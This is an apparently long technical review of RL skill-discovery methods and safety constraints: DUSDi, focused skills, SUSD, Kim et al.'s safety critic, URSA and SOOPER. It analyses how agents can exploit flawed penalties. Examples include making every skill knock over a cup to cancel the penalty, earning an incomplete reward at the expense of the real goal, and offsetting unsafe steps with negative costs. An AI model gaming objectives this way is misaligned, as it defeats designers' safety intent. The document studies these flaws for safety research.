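The closest earlier method is DUSDi, from Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Their aim was to make skills easy to combine, in the way that a driver can switch on the headlights without changing speed. A DUSDi label has one component for each state variable, and all the components act at once. With three variables and five settings for each, the agent can choose among 125 combinations. Training maximises

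Σᵢ [ I(Sⁱ; Zⁱ) − λ · I(S^¬ⁱ; Zⁱ) ]

I is mutual information, Sⁱ is the value of variable i, S^¬ⁱ is the values of all the other variables, and Zⁱ is the label's i-th component. The first term is large when the setting the agent chose for variable i can be inferred from that variable's value. The second term subtracts the information the other variables carry about the same choice.

Hu and colleagues require λ to be less than 1, and use 0.1 in all their experiments, because some variables depend on one another. If an agent can move one object only by using another as a tool, then any skill that controls the first object also affects the second, and a heavy penalty would cancel the reward for controlling either.

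Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that this penalty can miss damage, because a variable can be damaged and still carry no information about the skill. They give the example of a robot arm near a cup of coffee on a table. Suppose the arm has two equally likely skills, both for moving its gripper, and each skill either always knocks the cup over or never does.

| Skills that knock the cup over | Information in the cup about the skill | DUSDi penalty (λ = 0.1) | Average focused penalty (λ = 10) |
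|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.69 | 0.07 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If every skill knocks the cup over, you can't tell from the cup which skill ran, so the DUSDi penalty is the same as if no skill touched it. Worse, if only one skill knocks the cup over, the agent can remove the penalty by making every other skill knock it over too.

This matters most when variables are entangled. In MudWorld, collecting the treasure always makes the agent muddy, so an agent that ends up muddy was probably running a treasure skill. The mud is less revealing if the agent washes it off, or if other skills make the agent muddy too. Both lower the DUSDi penalty equally, whereas the focused penalty falls only when there is less mud.

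DUSDi has a second, more technical weakness. It can't compute mutual information exactly, so it trains discriminators and uses their success as an estimate. An imperfect discriminator underestimates the information. This is harmless for the first term, because the agent is then maximising a lower bound on the quantity it is meant to maximise. A penalty needs an upper bound, but Hu and colleagues say in a footnote that they kept the lower bound because upper bounds are complicated. A poor discriminator therefore makes the penalty too small.

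DUSDi did well for its own purpose. Hu and colleagues scored how close each label component came to affecting only one variable, with 1 as the ideal. In a simulated home, where a mobile robot switched appliances on and off with a remote control, DUSDi scored 0.83 and a version of DIAYN with the same kind of labels scored 0.02. DUSDi also learned faster than DIAYN on downstream tasks that required controlling several variables at once. But the score depends on which components predict which variables, so a cup that every skill knocks over would not affect it.

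### The three worlds

In a paper presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2025, Colaço Carr and colleagues compared unfocused, DUSDi and focused skills in three gridworlds. The agent chooses to move up, down, left or right, but with probability 0.1 it moves in one of the other three directions.

| World | State variables | Skills | Downstream task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourRooms | position; four tools, each collected or not | 8 for tools, 8 for position | collect all four tools |
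| ForageWorld | position; amounts of two resources; three plants, each intact or destroyed | 4 for resources, 12 for position | collect two units of each resource and destroy no plant |
| MudWorld | position; agent muddy or clean; treasure collected or not; number of muddy cells | 2 for treasure, 14 for position | collect the treasure and leave fewer than five muddy cells |

Every task also requires the agent to finish in the bottom-right corner, and gives a single reward of 1 for complete success. The plants don't grow back. A muddy agent dirties each empty cell it crosses until it reaches a puddle, so a treasure skill can only minimise side effects, not avoid them altogether.

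The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each state and action in a table instead of using a neural network. Each method had 16 skills, and each focused skill had one target variable. A skill could run for up to 40 steps in FourRooms and 20 in the other two worlds, though most learned to stop earlier. The general learning settings came from tuning the unfocused methods, so they did not favour the focused ones.

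### Coverage and downstream tasks

In FourRooms, the researchers ran every possible chain of skills up to a given length and recorded the fraction of all states those chains could end in. They plotted that fraction against the number of skills in the chain and measured the area under the curve. Focusing raised the area from 0.35 to 1.86 for VIC (5.3 times), from 0.62 to 1.69 for DIAYN (2.7 times) and from 0.61 to 1.84 for LSD (3.0 times).

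The side-effect penalty probably explains little of the gain. DUSDi covered about as many states with a much weaker penalty, so the gain seems to come from rewarding control of each variable separately. It also comes from prior information, because the focused and DUSDi methods are given the tools as separate variables, with two skills reserved for each tool. An unfocused method has to discover that tools matter, and its objective provides little incentive to do so, because a map has many distinguishable locations while a tool has only two states.

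The methods differed more sharply on the downstream tasks. An agent had 320 steps in FourRooms and 60 in the other worlds, and each result is an average over 50 training runs. Agents with unfocused skills failed at all three tasks. In FourRooms, where no task-relevant damage is possible, DUSDi and focused skills did about equally well. In ForageWorld the focused skills did significantly better, and in MudWorld they were the only ones that solved the task. In sample paths, agents using the DUSDi skills for resources and treasure destroyed nearby plants and did not wash after stepping in the mud, which may explain the difference. Colaço Carr and colleagues retuned the DUSDi penalty for these two worlds, but it didn't help. This fits the coffee-cup argument that increasing a penalty's weight doesn't help if it penalises the wrong quantity.

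The paper judges side effects by these paths and by success at the tasks, and does not report the number of side effects under its own definition. Focused skills clearly cause fewer side effects than the alternatives, but the results do not establish how many remain.

### Rewards that leave out the side effects

The most interesting experiment for safety gave the agents a downstream reward that left out part of the original goal. In ForageWorld, the agent earned a reward of 1 for bringing both resources to the corner, whatever happened to the plants. In MudWorld, it had to collect the treasure, wash and reach the corner, but could leave any amount of mud on the way. The researchers then measured how often the agents achieved the original goal, which also required intact plants in ForageWorld and fewer than five muddy cells in MudWorld.

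Agents with focused skills achieved the original goal in both worlds and with all three base methods. Agents with unfocused or DUSDi skills earned the incomplete reward at the expense of that goal.

By this stage the skills are fixed and the agent only chooses among them. If none of the skills tramples plants, an agent whose reward ignores plants has no convenient way to trample them. Earlier side-effect penalties changed a single-task agent's reward, whereas here the task reward is unchanged and the agent has fewer behaviours available.

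That protection should last only as long as the skills stay fixed. If somebody trained a focused skill further on the incomplete ForageWorld reward, much as Eysenbach and colleagues fine-tuned their skills, nothing would stop it from learning a shortcut across the plants. An agent that could choose single steps as well as skills could also cross them. Neither case was tested, so how quickly the protection would wear off is unknown.

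The test was also favourable because everything the incomplete reward left out was already among the state variables. Focused skills can avoid damage that the task doesn't mention, but only if someone has included what could be damaged in the state variables.

### How strong the penalty has to be

Colaço Carr and colleagues repeated the MudWorld task with different values of λ. With λ = 0, which removes the penalty, the skills could not solve the task even though they still had their own target variables, so the penalty is essential in this world. Raising λ generally improved performance, but very large values made it slightly worse.

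This trade-off is much milder than in SafeLife, where a heavy penalty left the agent doing almost nothing, probably because the focused penalty exempts the target variables. However high λ is, a tool skill can still pick up its tool and bring it home without penalty.

This is less reassuring when variables are entangled. Suppose the agent can't fetch the treasure without dirtying at least a tenth of the maximum number of cells the world could contain. The penalty is then at least λ/10, so when λ is above 28 it exceeds the 2.8 that a recognisable skill can earn, and the agent does better to leave the treasure where it is. The slight decline at high λ may be the start of this effect.

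The researchers also chose the weight λ less circularly than Krakovna and colleagues had. They based it on how well the skills trained in FourRooms, then kept it for the other two worlds, whose plants and mud had not influenced the choice. A setting that carries over from one small grid to two others is modest evidence of the kind a designer would need.

### What the endpoint penalty misses

VIC and LSD compare the last state of a skill with its first, so they don't penalise changes that are reversed before the skill ends. The focused version of DIAYN applies the penalty at each step, so a skill that holds a door open for ten steps is penalised ten times, even if it closes the door at the end. But it also penalises harmless detours, including every step a tool skill spends away from its starting cell.

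A different problem appears when skills run one after another. Each skill takes its starting state as the baseline, so small side effects can add up. If every skill in a chain of ten leaves one more muddy cell, the world ends up with ten. And if one skill leaves a cupboard open, a later skill with a different target is penalised for closing it, because that now counts as a change. The method therefore discourages repairs as much as new damage. An agent could learn separate skills that target the cupboard, but it would need a task that gave it a reason to run them.

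A penalty and a hard limit lead to different behaviour when the agent can slip. Suppose a route passes directly beside a plant for three steps, and a slip is equally likely in each of the three wrong directions. The chance of stepping on the plant is then 1/30 per step, or about 10% over the three steps. With λ = 10, this lowers the skill's expected reward by about 1, from 2.8 to 1.8. The agent would prefer a wider path if there was one, since a detour reduces its reward very little. If there wasn't, it would still take the route and destroy the plant about one time in ten, whereas a rule that no plant may ever be destroyed would forbid the route.

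### Larger worlds

A table of values is possible only when the agent can visit every state many times. Colaço Carr and colleagues are confident that their method will scale, because VIC, DIAYN and LSD do. That argument is reasonable for the first half of the focused reward, but the penalty needs more thought. In a continuous world, almost every variable ends at least slightly away from its starting value, so the count of side effects is close to its maximum for any skill and is no longer useful. The training penalty works better because it is proportional to distance, but then its scale matters. If a vase can be anywhere in a room ten metres long, the penalty for moving it ten centimetres is a hundredth of λ, whether it slides along a shelf or off the end. The designer would need another variable for whether the vase is intact.

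The nearest thing to a large-scale test is from Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *SUSD*, which divides a reward like LSD's among the state variables. At each step the agent earns

r = Σᵢ wᵢ · (φᵢ(sⁱₜ₊₁) − φᵢ(sⁱₜ)) · zⁱ, where wᵢ = √( −log q(sⁱₜ₊₁ | sₜ) )

Each variable has its own representation φᵢ and its own part zⁱ of the label. The model q predicts how likely each change is under the current skills, and the weight wᵢ is larger for less likely changes. A change with a predicted probability of 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.3, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets about 2.1. This weighting is meant to stop the agent from spending all its time on whatever is easiest to move, usually its own body.

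One test used a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, butter, a meatball, a pot, a stove and a button, all described by a list of 142 numbers. After training without any task, the robot ran for 10,000 steps, switching to a random skill every 50 steps. With SUSD, the butter was in the pot for about 40 steps on average and the meatball for about 59. With DUSDi the figures were 0 and 2.5, and with LSD and METRA both were zero. The SUSD figures varied a lot between runs, but the gap is large. SUSD also generally learned downstream tasks better than the earlier methods, both in this kitchen and in a world with ten agents to control at once, over three runs each.

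So rewarding control of separate variables does carry over to continuous and fairly complicated worlds. The penalty for side effects remains untested there, because SUSD has none. Its weights can even encourage side effects. If the kitchen contained a vase that the skills hardly ever disturbed, a change to the vase would carry one of the highest weights. In principle, the two ideas are easy to combine by applying the SUSD reward only to a skill's target variables and subtracting a penalty for changes to the rest, but neither paper tried this.

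As in the gridworlds, a person must supply the variables for SUSD, and Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah tested the effect of choosing them badly. In a simple shooting game, the natural variables are the agent, the ammunition and the target. Splitting the agent into two arbitrary halves or merging it with the ammunition made the skills less useful for downstream tasks. They attribute the effect of splitting to the reward, which adds up one term per variable and so can't represent anything that depends on two variables together. In the ten-agent world, treating each agent and the station it uses as one variable worked better than treating them as two, which a designer could know only by understanding the task.

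A bad division into variables would probably harm a side-effect penalty more than it would harm these rewards. If the cup and the gripper were one variable, any skill that targeted the gripper could knock the cup over without a penalty.

### Learning the variables from images

A robot with a camera receives pixels rather than a separate variable for each object, such as a cup. To work around this, Hu and colleagues first trained a separate network to pick out objects in images of 64 by 64 pixels, then ran DUSDi on its output. On two downstream tasks in the ten-agent world, this worked about as well as using hand-written variables. That world consists of coloured dots that move separately, which is close to ideal for a network that picks out objects.

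A more general approach uses the agent's own actions. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, give the example of a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Comparing the effect of flipping the power switch with the effect of doing nothing can isolate "on or off" as a separate property, and the same comparison with the other switch can isolate colour.

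In their method, a network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and a second model learns how likely each next state is after each action. The method then compares each action a with a special action a₀ that does nothing. The probability of the next state is a product with one factor per variable, and for a variable that the action doesn't affect, the factor is the same under a and a₀. Those factors cancel:

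log [ T(s′ | s, a) / T(s′ | s, a₀) ] = log [ T(s′ʲ | s, a) / T(s′ʲ | s, a₀) ]

T is the transition probability and j is the one variable that the action affects. The method trains classifiers to recognise which action led to a change, which pushes each number in the list towards describing one controllable variable. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues proved that the learned numbers match the true variables, apart from their order and scale, under certain conditions, including that every variable responds to some action and that the learned model attributes each action's effect to at most one variable.

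The method was tested on small images of grid games. In the hardest, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key and open a door. On average, a learned variable explained 57% of the variation in the true variable it matched best, and 25% of the variation in another variable. Ideally, these figures would be 100% and close to zero. Part of the shortfall comes from the door's position, which the method can't find because the agent can't change it. That gap is harmless for side effects, since the agent can't cause any by moving the door.

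The 25% is more worrying. If a learned "key" variable also partly tracks the agent's position, walking across the room looks like interfering with the key. A focused penalty on that variable would discourage walking and be a poor guide to what happened to the key.

The proof also fits poorly with the worlds in which focused skills did best. In ForageWorld, a plant dies only when the agent steps on it, so no action affects the plant without also changing the agent's position, and the cancellation above leaves the two variables mixed together. The same is true of the mud. The side-effect penalty exists to protect these variables, but they are among the hardest to separate with this method. Still, in a taxi game where the passenger moves only when the taxi does, the method separated the two better than competing methods, though not perfectly.

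Robots that handle objects constantly face this problem. *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (Shen, Chuck and colleagues, 2026) models an object's next state as depending only on its present one, unless the robot is touching it, in which case the robot's position and action matter too. A robot arm therefore can't move a cup without moving itself, much as the agent in MudWorld can't reach the treasure and stay clean. But the arm can return to its original position afterwards, so a focused skill for the cup would still be possible. Shen and colleagues went on to train a real robot to play air hockey, but they also started with a state that somebody had already divided into paddle and puck.

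## Skills constrained by a learned safety estimate on two robots

A focused skill reward penalises damage but does not forbid it. A designer would rather set a limit for a robot that could crush its own hand or fall on its back, and two groups have built one into skill training. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to handle a box. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a real four-legged robot to walk in many different ways. Both methods learn to estimate future danger and penalise it with a weight that adjusts during training. This made the simulated robot's skills much safer, but neither method enforces its limit as a hard constraint.

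### Safety-aware skill discovery

A robot may get dozens of tasks over its working life, while its limits on speed and force stay the same. Kim and colleagues wanted to handle those limits once, while the robot learns its skills. Later tasks then differ only in their rewards, and an agent that solves them by choosing among safe skills needs no safety training of its own. They called this problem safety-aware skill discovery. An earlier workshop version, *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, promised "safety guarantees", but "safety-aware" is more accurate.

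The objective is

maximise I(z; s, s′) subject to E[u(s)] < ε

Here I(z; s, s′) is the mutual information between the skill's label z and a step from state s to state s′. The indicator u(s) is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The formula averages over all the states the robot visits, so the constraint bounds the share of unsafe steps, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a bound on the probability of a violation. With ε = 0.01 and episodes of 300 steps, a robot that broke a limit on one step of every episode would still satisfy the constraint.

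The algorithm replaces this average with a safety critic, which looks ahead:

Q_safe(s, a) = u(s) + (1 − u(s)) · γ_safe · E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value at one step through the value at the next. Hao and colleagues' function F follows the same rule, but here the rule applies to a state and an action together. A neural network learns Q_safe by reducing the squared difference between the equation's two sides. With γ_safe = 0.9, an action that is certain to lead to a violation fifty steps later scores only 0.005, so it would count as safe under a threshold of 0.01.

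The critic comes from *Learning to be Safe* (2020). Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues trained it on a practice task where failures did no harm, then used it on a new task to rule out any action whose estimated risk of failure was too high. Kim and colleagues transfer the skills instead of the critic, which shapes the skills during training, so no safety check runs when the skills are used later.

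To combine diversity with safety, the method looks for a policy that maximises, and a weight λ ≥ 0 that minimises,

E[ Q_skill(s, a, z) − λ · (Q_safe(s, a) − ε) ]

where Q_skill estimates future skill reward. This is the Lagrange multiplier method, the usual way of turning a constraint into a penalty. The multiplier λ rises while the average estimated risk is above ε and falls when it is below:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (average Q_safe − ε) )

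Suppose ε = 0.05 and the step size η is 0.1. While the average risk is 0.25, each update adds 0.02 to λ. If the risk drops to 0.01, each update subtracts 0.004. Overman and Bayati's self-adjusting weight follows nearly the same rule, except that it adjusts while the agent is in use.

A single λ applies to every state and skill, so safe skills can offset a dangerous one. If one skill in a hundred always led straight to a violation and the rest never did, the average risk would be about 0.01. With ε = 0.05, λ would fall, and the agent would have little reason to fix the bad skill.

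### Training on random sequences of skills

Each round of training runs as follows.

1. The robot draws a skill label at random and follows that skill for 100 steps. It then draws another label, and then a third, for 300 steps in all.
2. It records every step and whether the state was unsafe.
3. It updates the discriminator and uses it to compute the skill rewards.
4. It updates the safety critic on the same data.
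5. It updates the skill policy by proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm Wainwright and Eckersley used in SafeLife, and then updates λ.

The random sequences are meant to keep the skills safe when the robot chains them. If every skill began with the arms at rest, the robot would never practise starting one with an arm already moving. The sequences also affect how a skill ends, because the critic's estimate extends past the switch to the next skill. A skill that leaves the box at the edge of its allowed area therefore loses reward if the next skill often pushes the box out. In the earlier braking example, the first driving skill would lose reward because a gentle stop might come next.

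The critic receives the state and the action but not the skill's label, so a careful skill and a rough one that take the same action in the same state get the same estimate, an average over what each would do afterwards. Kim and colleagues don't report whether this made the careful skills too cautious or the rough ones too risky.

### Two arms, a box and five limits

The robot, AMBIDEX, has two arms with 14 joints between them. Kim and colleagues simulated 16,000 copies of it in parallel, each at a table with a box, and training took up to 12 hours on a single graphics processor. A state counted as unsafe if it broke any of five limits:

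- Every joint stays within 95% of its physical limits.
- No joint turns faster than 10 radians per second.
- Contact forces on the robot stay below 100 newtons.
- The hands move no faster than 2 metres per second.
- The box stays within the robot's reach.

The experiment used LSD's skill reward, computed only on the box's position and orientation. This is a focused skill reward without the side-effect penalty. The environment contained only a robot, a table and a box, so there was little else to disturb and the experiment gives no evidence on side effects.

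Because LSD rewards distance, the skills trained without a safety constraint kept pushing the box out of reach and pressed on it too hard. The constrained skills kept the box in the workspace and the forces below the limit.

Kim and colleagues call an episode unsafe if it breaks any limit even once. Their "safety rate" is the share of episodes without a violation, although one sentence of the paper defines it as the share of unsafe episodes. The safety rate rose as they lowered ε and settled early in training. Lowering ε did not clearly reduce the skill reward, but they doubt that this would hold for other rewards, limits or robots.

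They then ran the finished skills in ways that differed from training. Switching skills more or less often than every 100 steps hardly changed the safety rate. Running episodes beyond 300 steps lowered the rate gradually, though it stayed above 90%. Some decline is unavoidable, because a longer episode has more chances to include a violation. If each 300-step stretch had an independent 3% chance of a violation, only 74% of 3,000-step episodes would have none.

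In the downstream tasks, the robot had to turn the box to a target orientation, move it to a target position, or do both. A second policy learned which skill to run, with a reward that depended only on how close the box was to the target. Kim and colleagues compared using safe skills, using unconstrained skills, and learning each task and its safety critic from scratch. With unconstrained skills, the robot learned faster than from scratch, but it broke a limit in almost every episode. With safe skills, it learned faster still, performed better and had the best safety rate.

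Surprisingly, adding limits made learning faster. Kim and colleagues suggest that the safe skills leave fewer behaviours to search through, and Srinivasan and colleagues also found faster learning with a safety critic. The limit on the box's position probably explains part of the speedup, since a robot can't turn or place a box it has already pushed out of reach. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this limit builds in knowledge of the tasks and would make no sense for a robot that had to throw things. They also note that it's unfair to compare learning from scratch with methods that have already had a long training phase.

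A learned safety estimate can make skills that almost always break a limit usually stay within it, and the improvement holds when the robot chains them. A safety rate between 90% and 99% would still be far too low for a robot working next to people. Kim and colleagues left the transfer to a real robot for later work.

### URSA on a walking robot

URSA, the method of Grillotti and colleagues, learns directly on a physical robot, the Unitree A1, which has four legs and 12 motorised joints. In the main experiment, it receives a task reward for walking forward from the start of training, so it does not learn entirely without a task. It has to discover a range of ways to walk for itself.

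In URSA, a skill's label z lists the average feature values that the robot's behaviour should have, whereas a label in VIC or LSD is arbitrary until training gives it a meaning. If the features record which feet are on the ground, the skill (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) means keeping the left feet down 80% of the time and the right feet 30%, which might look like a limp. In the main experiment, a neural network learned two features from the joint angles and the height of the body.

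URSA builds on *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), which learns a model of how the robot and its surroundings respond to actions, then trains the policy on sequences the model predicts. This greatly reduces the training time needed on the real robot. With this method, an A1 robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour.

For each skill, URSA tries to solve

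maximise V(s, z) subject to ‖(1 − γ)ψ(s, z) − z‖ ≤ δ and C(s, z) ≤ 0

V is the expected discounted reward. ψ is the expected discounted sum of the features, so multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a kind of average, which must stay within δ of the requested skill. C is the expected discounted cost from state s onwards, the same sum that an expected-cost constraint limits. The designer chooses by hand which states are safe and sets a cost function c that is zero or negative in those states and positive in others.

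URSA has two multipliers, one for each constraint. Both come from neural networks that take the state and the skill as input, so the penalty can be heavy for a lurching gait and light for a steady one. That is an advantage over the single λ of Kim and colleagues. The multipliers stay between 0 and 1, and the policy maximises

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) · V − λ₁(1 − λ₂) · (distance from the skill − δ) − λ₂ · C

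With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.8, the safety term has a weight of 0.8, and the reward and skill terms have weights of 0.1 each. At λ₂ = 1, only the safety term counts. The robot should therefore learn to be safe first, then to match the skill, and then to earn more reward.

### A repertoire built from safe states

URSA keeps a repertoire of up to 4,096 feature lists that the robot has already produced, because arbitrary average features would often be impossible to achieve, or achievable only with the robot lying down. It adds a new list only if the robot was in a safe state at that moment. Once the repertoire is full, each new list replaces whichever entry is closest to another, which keeps the entries spread out. URSA chooses a skill to practise by picking an entry at random and adding noise.

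This keeps out clearly bad poses, but it checks each moment separately. A robot that is tipping over passes through upright states as it falls, and the features of those states can enter the repertoire. The designer's list of safe states doesn't identify the safe region, the states from which the robot could still avoid a fall.

A feature list taken from one moment may also describe something the robot can't keep up. In a second experiment, Grillotti and colleagues used forward speed and turning speed as the features. Tracking got worse as the requested speeds moved away from zero, probably because the robot could reach some speeds only for an instant. The added noise can also produce requests that no safe state ever matched.

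Grillotti and colleagues collected five hours of data on the real robot, or about 360,000 steps at 20 actions per second. In simulation, URSA's skills covered four times as wide a range of average joint angles as the two alternatives, DayDreamer and DOMiNiC. DayDreamer learns a single way of walking, while DOMiNiC learned eight, all required to earn close to the best possible reward.

The damage tests disabled a joint, a whole leg or two legs. A search procedure then tried up to eight of URSA's skills on the damaged robot, using each result to choose the next. URSA did better than all the alternatives in 5 of 9 simulated scenarios and 3 of 5 real ones. The real results are medians of only two runs, and DOMiNiC's gaits often worked better after the most severe damage in simulation. Still, having many gaits to choose from evidently helps a damaged robot keep walking.

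The tests measure variety, reward and tracking error, but not safety, such as how often the robot fell. No comparison removes only the safety constraint. The search after damage also picks skills by reward without checking safety, even though a gait that kept an intact robot upright might well topple one with a disabled leg.

### When safe steps pay for unsafe ones

URSA's constraint requires a total cost of zero or less, but a robot can meet it and still enter unsafe states if safe states have negative costs that offset the unsafe ones. For example, suppose a robot has a cost of −0.1 on each of ten safe steps and +0.5 on one unsafe step. Without discounting, the total is −0.5, which satisfies the constraint despite the unsafe step.

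URSA's walking experiment has a cost of exactly this kind:

c = 0.7 − upright score

In DayDreamer, the upright score is (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the body's tilt angle. (The published formula has a minus sign instead of the plus, but that would make the maximum reward of 14 that Wu and colleagues give impossible.) The costs below assume that URSA kept this definition.

| Position of the robot | Upright score | Cost per step |
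|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1 | −0.3 |
| Tilted by 66° | 0.7 | 0 |
| On its side | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| On its back | 0 | +0.7 |

Without discounting, a robot could spend 30% of its time on its back and 70% upright, and the total would be zero. It could spend 60% of its time on its side with the same result.

Discounting and requiring the constraint to hold in every state help, but the robot can still fall without violating the constraint. URSA uses γ = 0.995. Suppose the robot falls on its back, stays there for 70 steps (3.5 seconds) and then stands upright from then on. Counted from the moment of the fall, the time on its back adds about 41.4 to the discounted cost and the time upright subtracts about 42.2. The total is −0.8, so the constraint holds even while the robot is upside down. It also holds before the fall, because standing upright only lowers the total. The damage in a fall happens on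 landing, which may take a single step.

The reward also favours staying upright, which discourages a trained robot from lying down, but C ≤ 0 does not mean "never fall".

The remedy is simple, and Grillotti and colleagues already had it in their speed-tracking experiment. There, the cost adds up terms of the form

max(0.7 − score, 0)

for the robot's posture and three groups of joints. These terms are never negative, so no safe step can pay for an unsafe one. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, state the general fact. If costs can't be negative, an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero. On paper, then, the speed-tracking experiment has a hard limit and the walking experiment does not. Kim and colleagues' indicator is never negative either, so nothing offsets a violation there, but any ε above zero leaves room for some.

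Methods trained with a hard safety limit can still violate it often. Wagner and colleagues trained ten existing methods with the cost limit set to zero, on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards. One was PPO with a multiplier, the combination Kim and colleagues use for skills. On the harder versions of PointGoal and CarGoal, it avoided violations in only 47% and 45% of episodes. A related multiplier method avoided them in 79% and 75% of episodes but earned almost no reward.

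Part of the reason is that a multiplier works badly with a limit of zero. The cost can never drop below the limit, so λ can rise but never fall. If λ starts too low, the agent stays unsafe for a long time, and if it climbs too high, the agent stays overcautious permanently. Wagner and colleagues' own method has no multiplier. Each update must achieve a set fraction, usually 75%, of the largest cost reduction available, and can use the rest of the change to increase reward. The method earned much more reward on these two tasks, but only 68% and 66% of its episodes were free of violations. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards once the agent is in use.

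### Violations during training

A safety critic needs examples of falls to learn which actions lead to them. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states, so they collect the examples somewhere harmless, such as in a simulator or on a real robot that moves slowly with a person standing by.

Breaking safety limits during training did no harm in Kim and colleagues' method, because all 16,000 robots were simulated. If 5% of them broke a limit in a round of training, that would be 800 unsafe episodes, each of which would be a real collision on a physical robot.

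URSA trained on a real robot, but its rule about safe states applies only to the repertoire. The robot still visits unsafe states while it practises, and URSA trains on that data too. Wu and colleagues' A1 fell on its back several times during training. An A1 is sturdy enough to survive this and can learn to get up again, but a robot arm that makes unsafe movements near a person's face could injure them.

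A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trained a critic to err on the side of predicting failure, and proved a bound on the probability of failure during training. Failures still happened with the threshold at zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training, when a new skill is least competent and most needs protection.

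Even with an accurate critic, the multiplier reacts late. In the earlier example, 50 updates with a risk of 0.25 raise λ from 0 to 1. After the risk drops to 0.01, λ takes 250 updates to return to 0. The agent therefore takes too much risk while λ builds up and is too cautious long after the danger has passed. When λ has fallen far enough, the cycle can start again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) compared the multiplier to a controller that responds only to accumulated past error in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They added terms for the present error and its rate of change, which damped the swings.

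The swings around the constraint limit can be large. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) followed one multiplier method for 2,000 updates over ten runs. About two thirds of the policies the method produced during training broke a constraint. Over the second half of training, the average value of the constrained quantity was almost exactly at the limit, as the method's theory predicts.

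URSA's multipliers are neural networks, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes the swings worse. Raising the penalty in a dangerous state also raises it in similar states that are safe. And when the policy starts to avoid a dangerous area, the network gets no more data from there and may forget that the area was dangerous. Their method adds a penalty on the squared violation, which responds immediately, and trains the network towards the target

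max( λ(s) + ρF(s), 0 )

where F(s) measures the future violations expected from state s and ρ sets the size of the step. In simulation this gave steadier training and fewer violations. Nobody seems to have tried it on skills, but URSA would be an obvious place to start.

These changes reduce violations during training without ruling them out. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by no more than a fixed amount. That amount depends on the bias of the learning algorithm's estimates and on how many episodes it runs before each update. The proof requires more episodes for policies with more parameters. With 100,000 parameters, gradient components no larger than 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, it requires about 350 million episodes per update. In practice,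 the method used far looser estimates to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, did train on a real machine, a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to a goal. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is known to be safe and goes back to it whenever

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost ≥ budget

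The estimate is the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy, plus a penalty wherever the learned model of the car is uncertain. The penalty raises the estimate for untested actions. With a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 2, the car could take an action with an estimate of 2.5 but not one with an estimate of 3.5. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the budget throughout.

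This method handles the early phase of training better than anything in URSA. But its budget still limits expected cost, and Wendl and colleagues leave limits on individual states for future work. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, which a robot learning its first skills doesn't have. A designer could write one by hand for some robots, such as a routine that makes a walking robot crouch, but a robot arm holding a full glass over somebody's lap has no equally obvious safe action.

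## Separate rewards for separate state variables on a walking robot

The methods of Kim et al. and Grillotti et al. automatically adjust the weight of the safety penalty during training. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal et al., 2025) uses a simpler method, in which the weights do not depend on how often the robot breaks a limit. The ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, learned its skills in simulation, with a separate skill reward for each of several state variables. The real robot then performed them without further training. The method has no hard limits and no general penalty for side effects. In the main experiments, every variable with a skill reward described the robot's own body.

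### Dividing the robot's state

The user first chooses the state variables. For the ANYmal-D, these were the body's position, velocity, turning speed and height, plus its roll and pitch (how far it leans sideways and forwards). Each experiment used some of them. As in DUSDi, each skill label has one component per variable, so an operator can command the robot to turn while crouching.

The user also picks a skill reward for each variable. METRA rewards covering distance, which suits position because a robot can always walk further, but suits roll and pitch poorly because it can lean only so far. DIAYN suits roll and pitch better because it rewards skills for being easy to tell apart, so a few clearly different angles are enough.

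Cathomen and colleagues tested this choice with two variables, position and turning speed. For each method they ran more than 10,000 skills, averaged the state over each run, and measured diversity as the standard deviation of those averages. The table gives the mean and spread over five training runs.

| Skill rewards | Diversity of position | Diversity of turning speed |
|---|---|---|
| One DIAYN reward for both variables | 0.39 ± 0.18 | 1.07 ± 0.53 |
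| One METRA reward for both variables | 9.83 ± 0.81 | 0.21 ± 0.02 |
| Separate DIAYN rewards | 1.36 ± 0.33 | 1.81 ± 0.08 |
| Separate METRA rewards | 8.84 ± 1.41 | 0.27 ± 0.08 |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning speed | 8.78 ± 0.67 | 1.03 ± 0.48 |

The mixed version isn't the best in either column, but it is the only one whose skills vary a lot in both.

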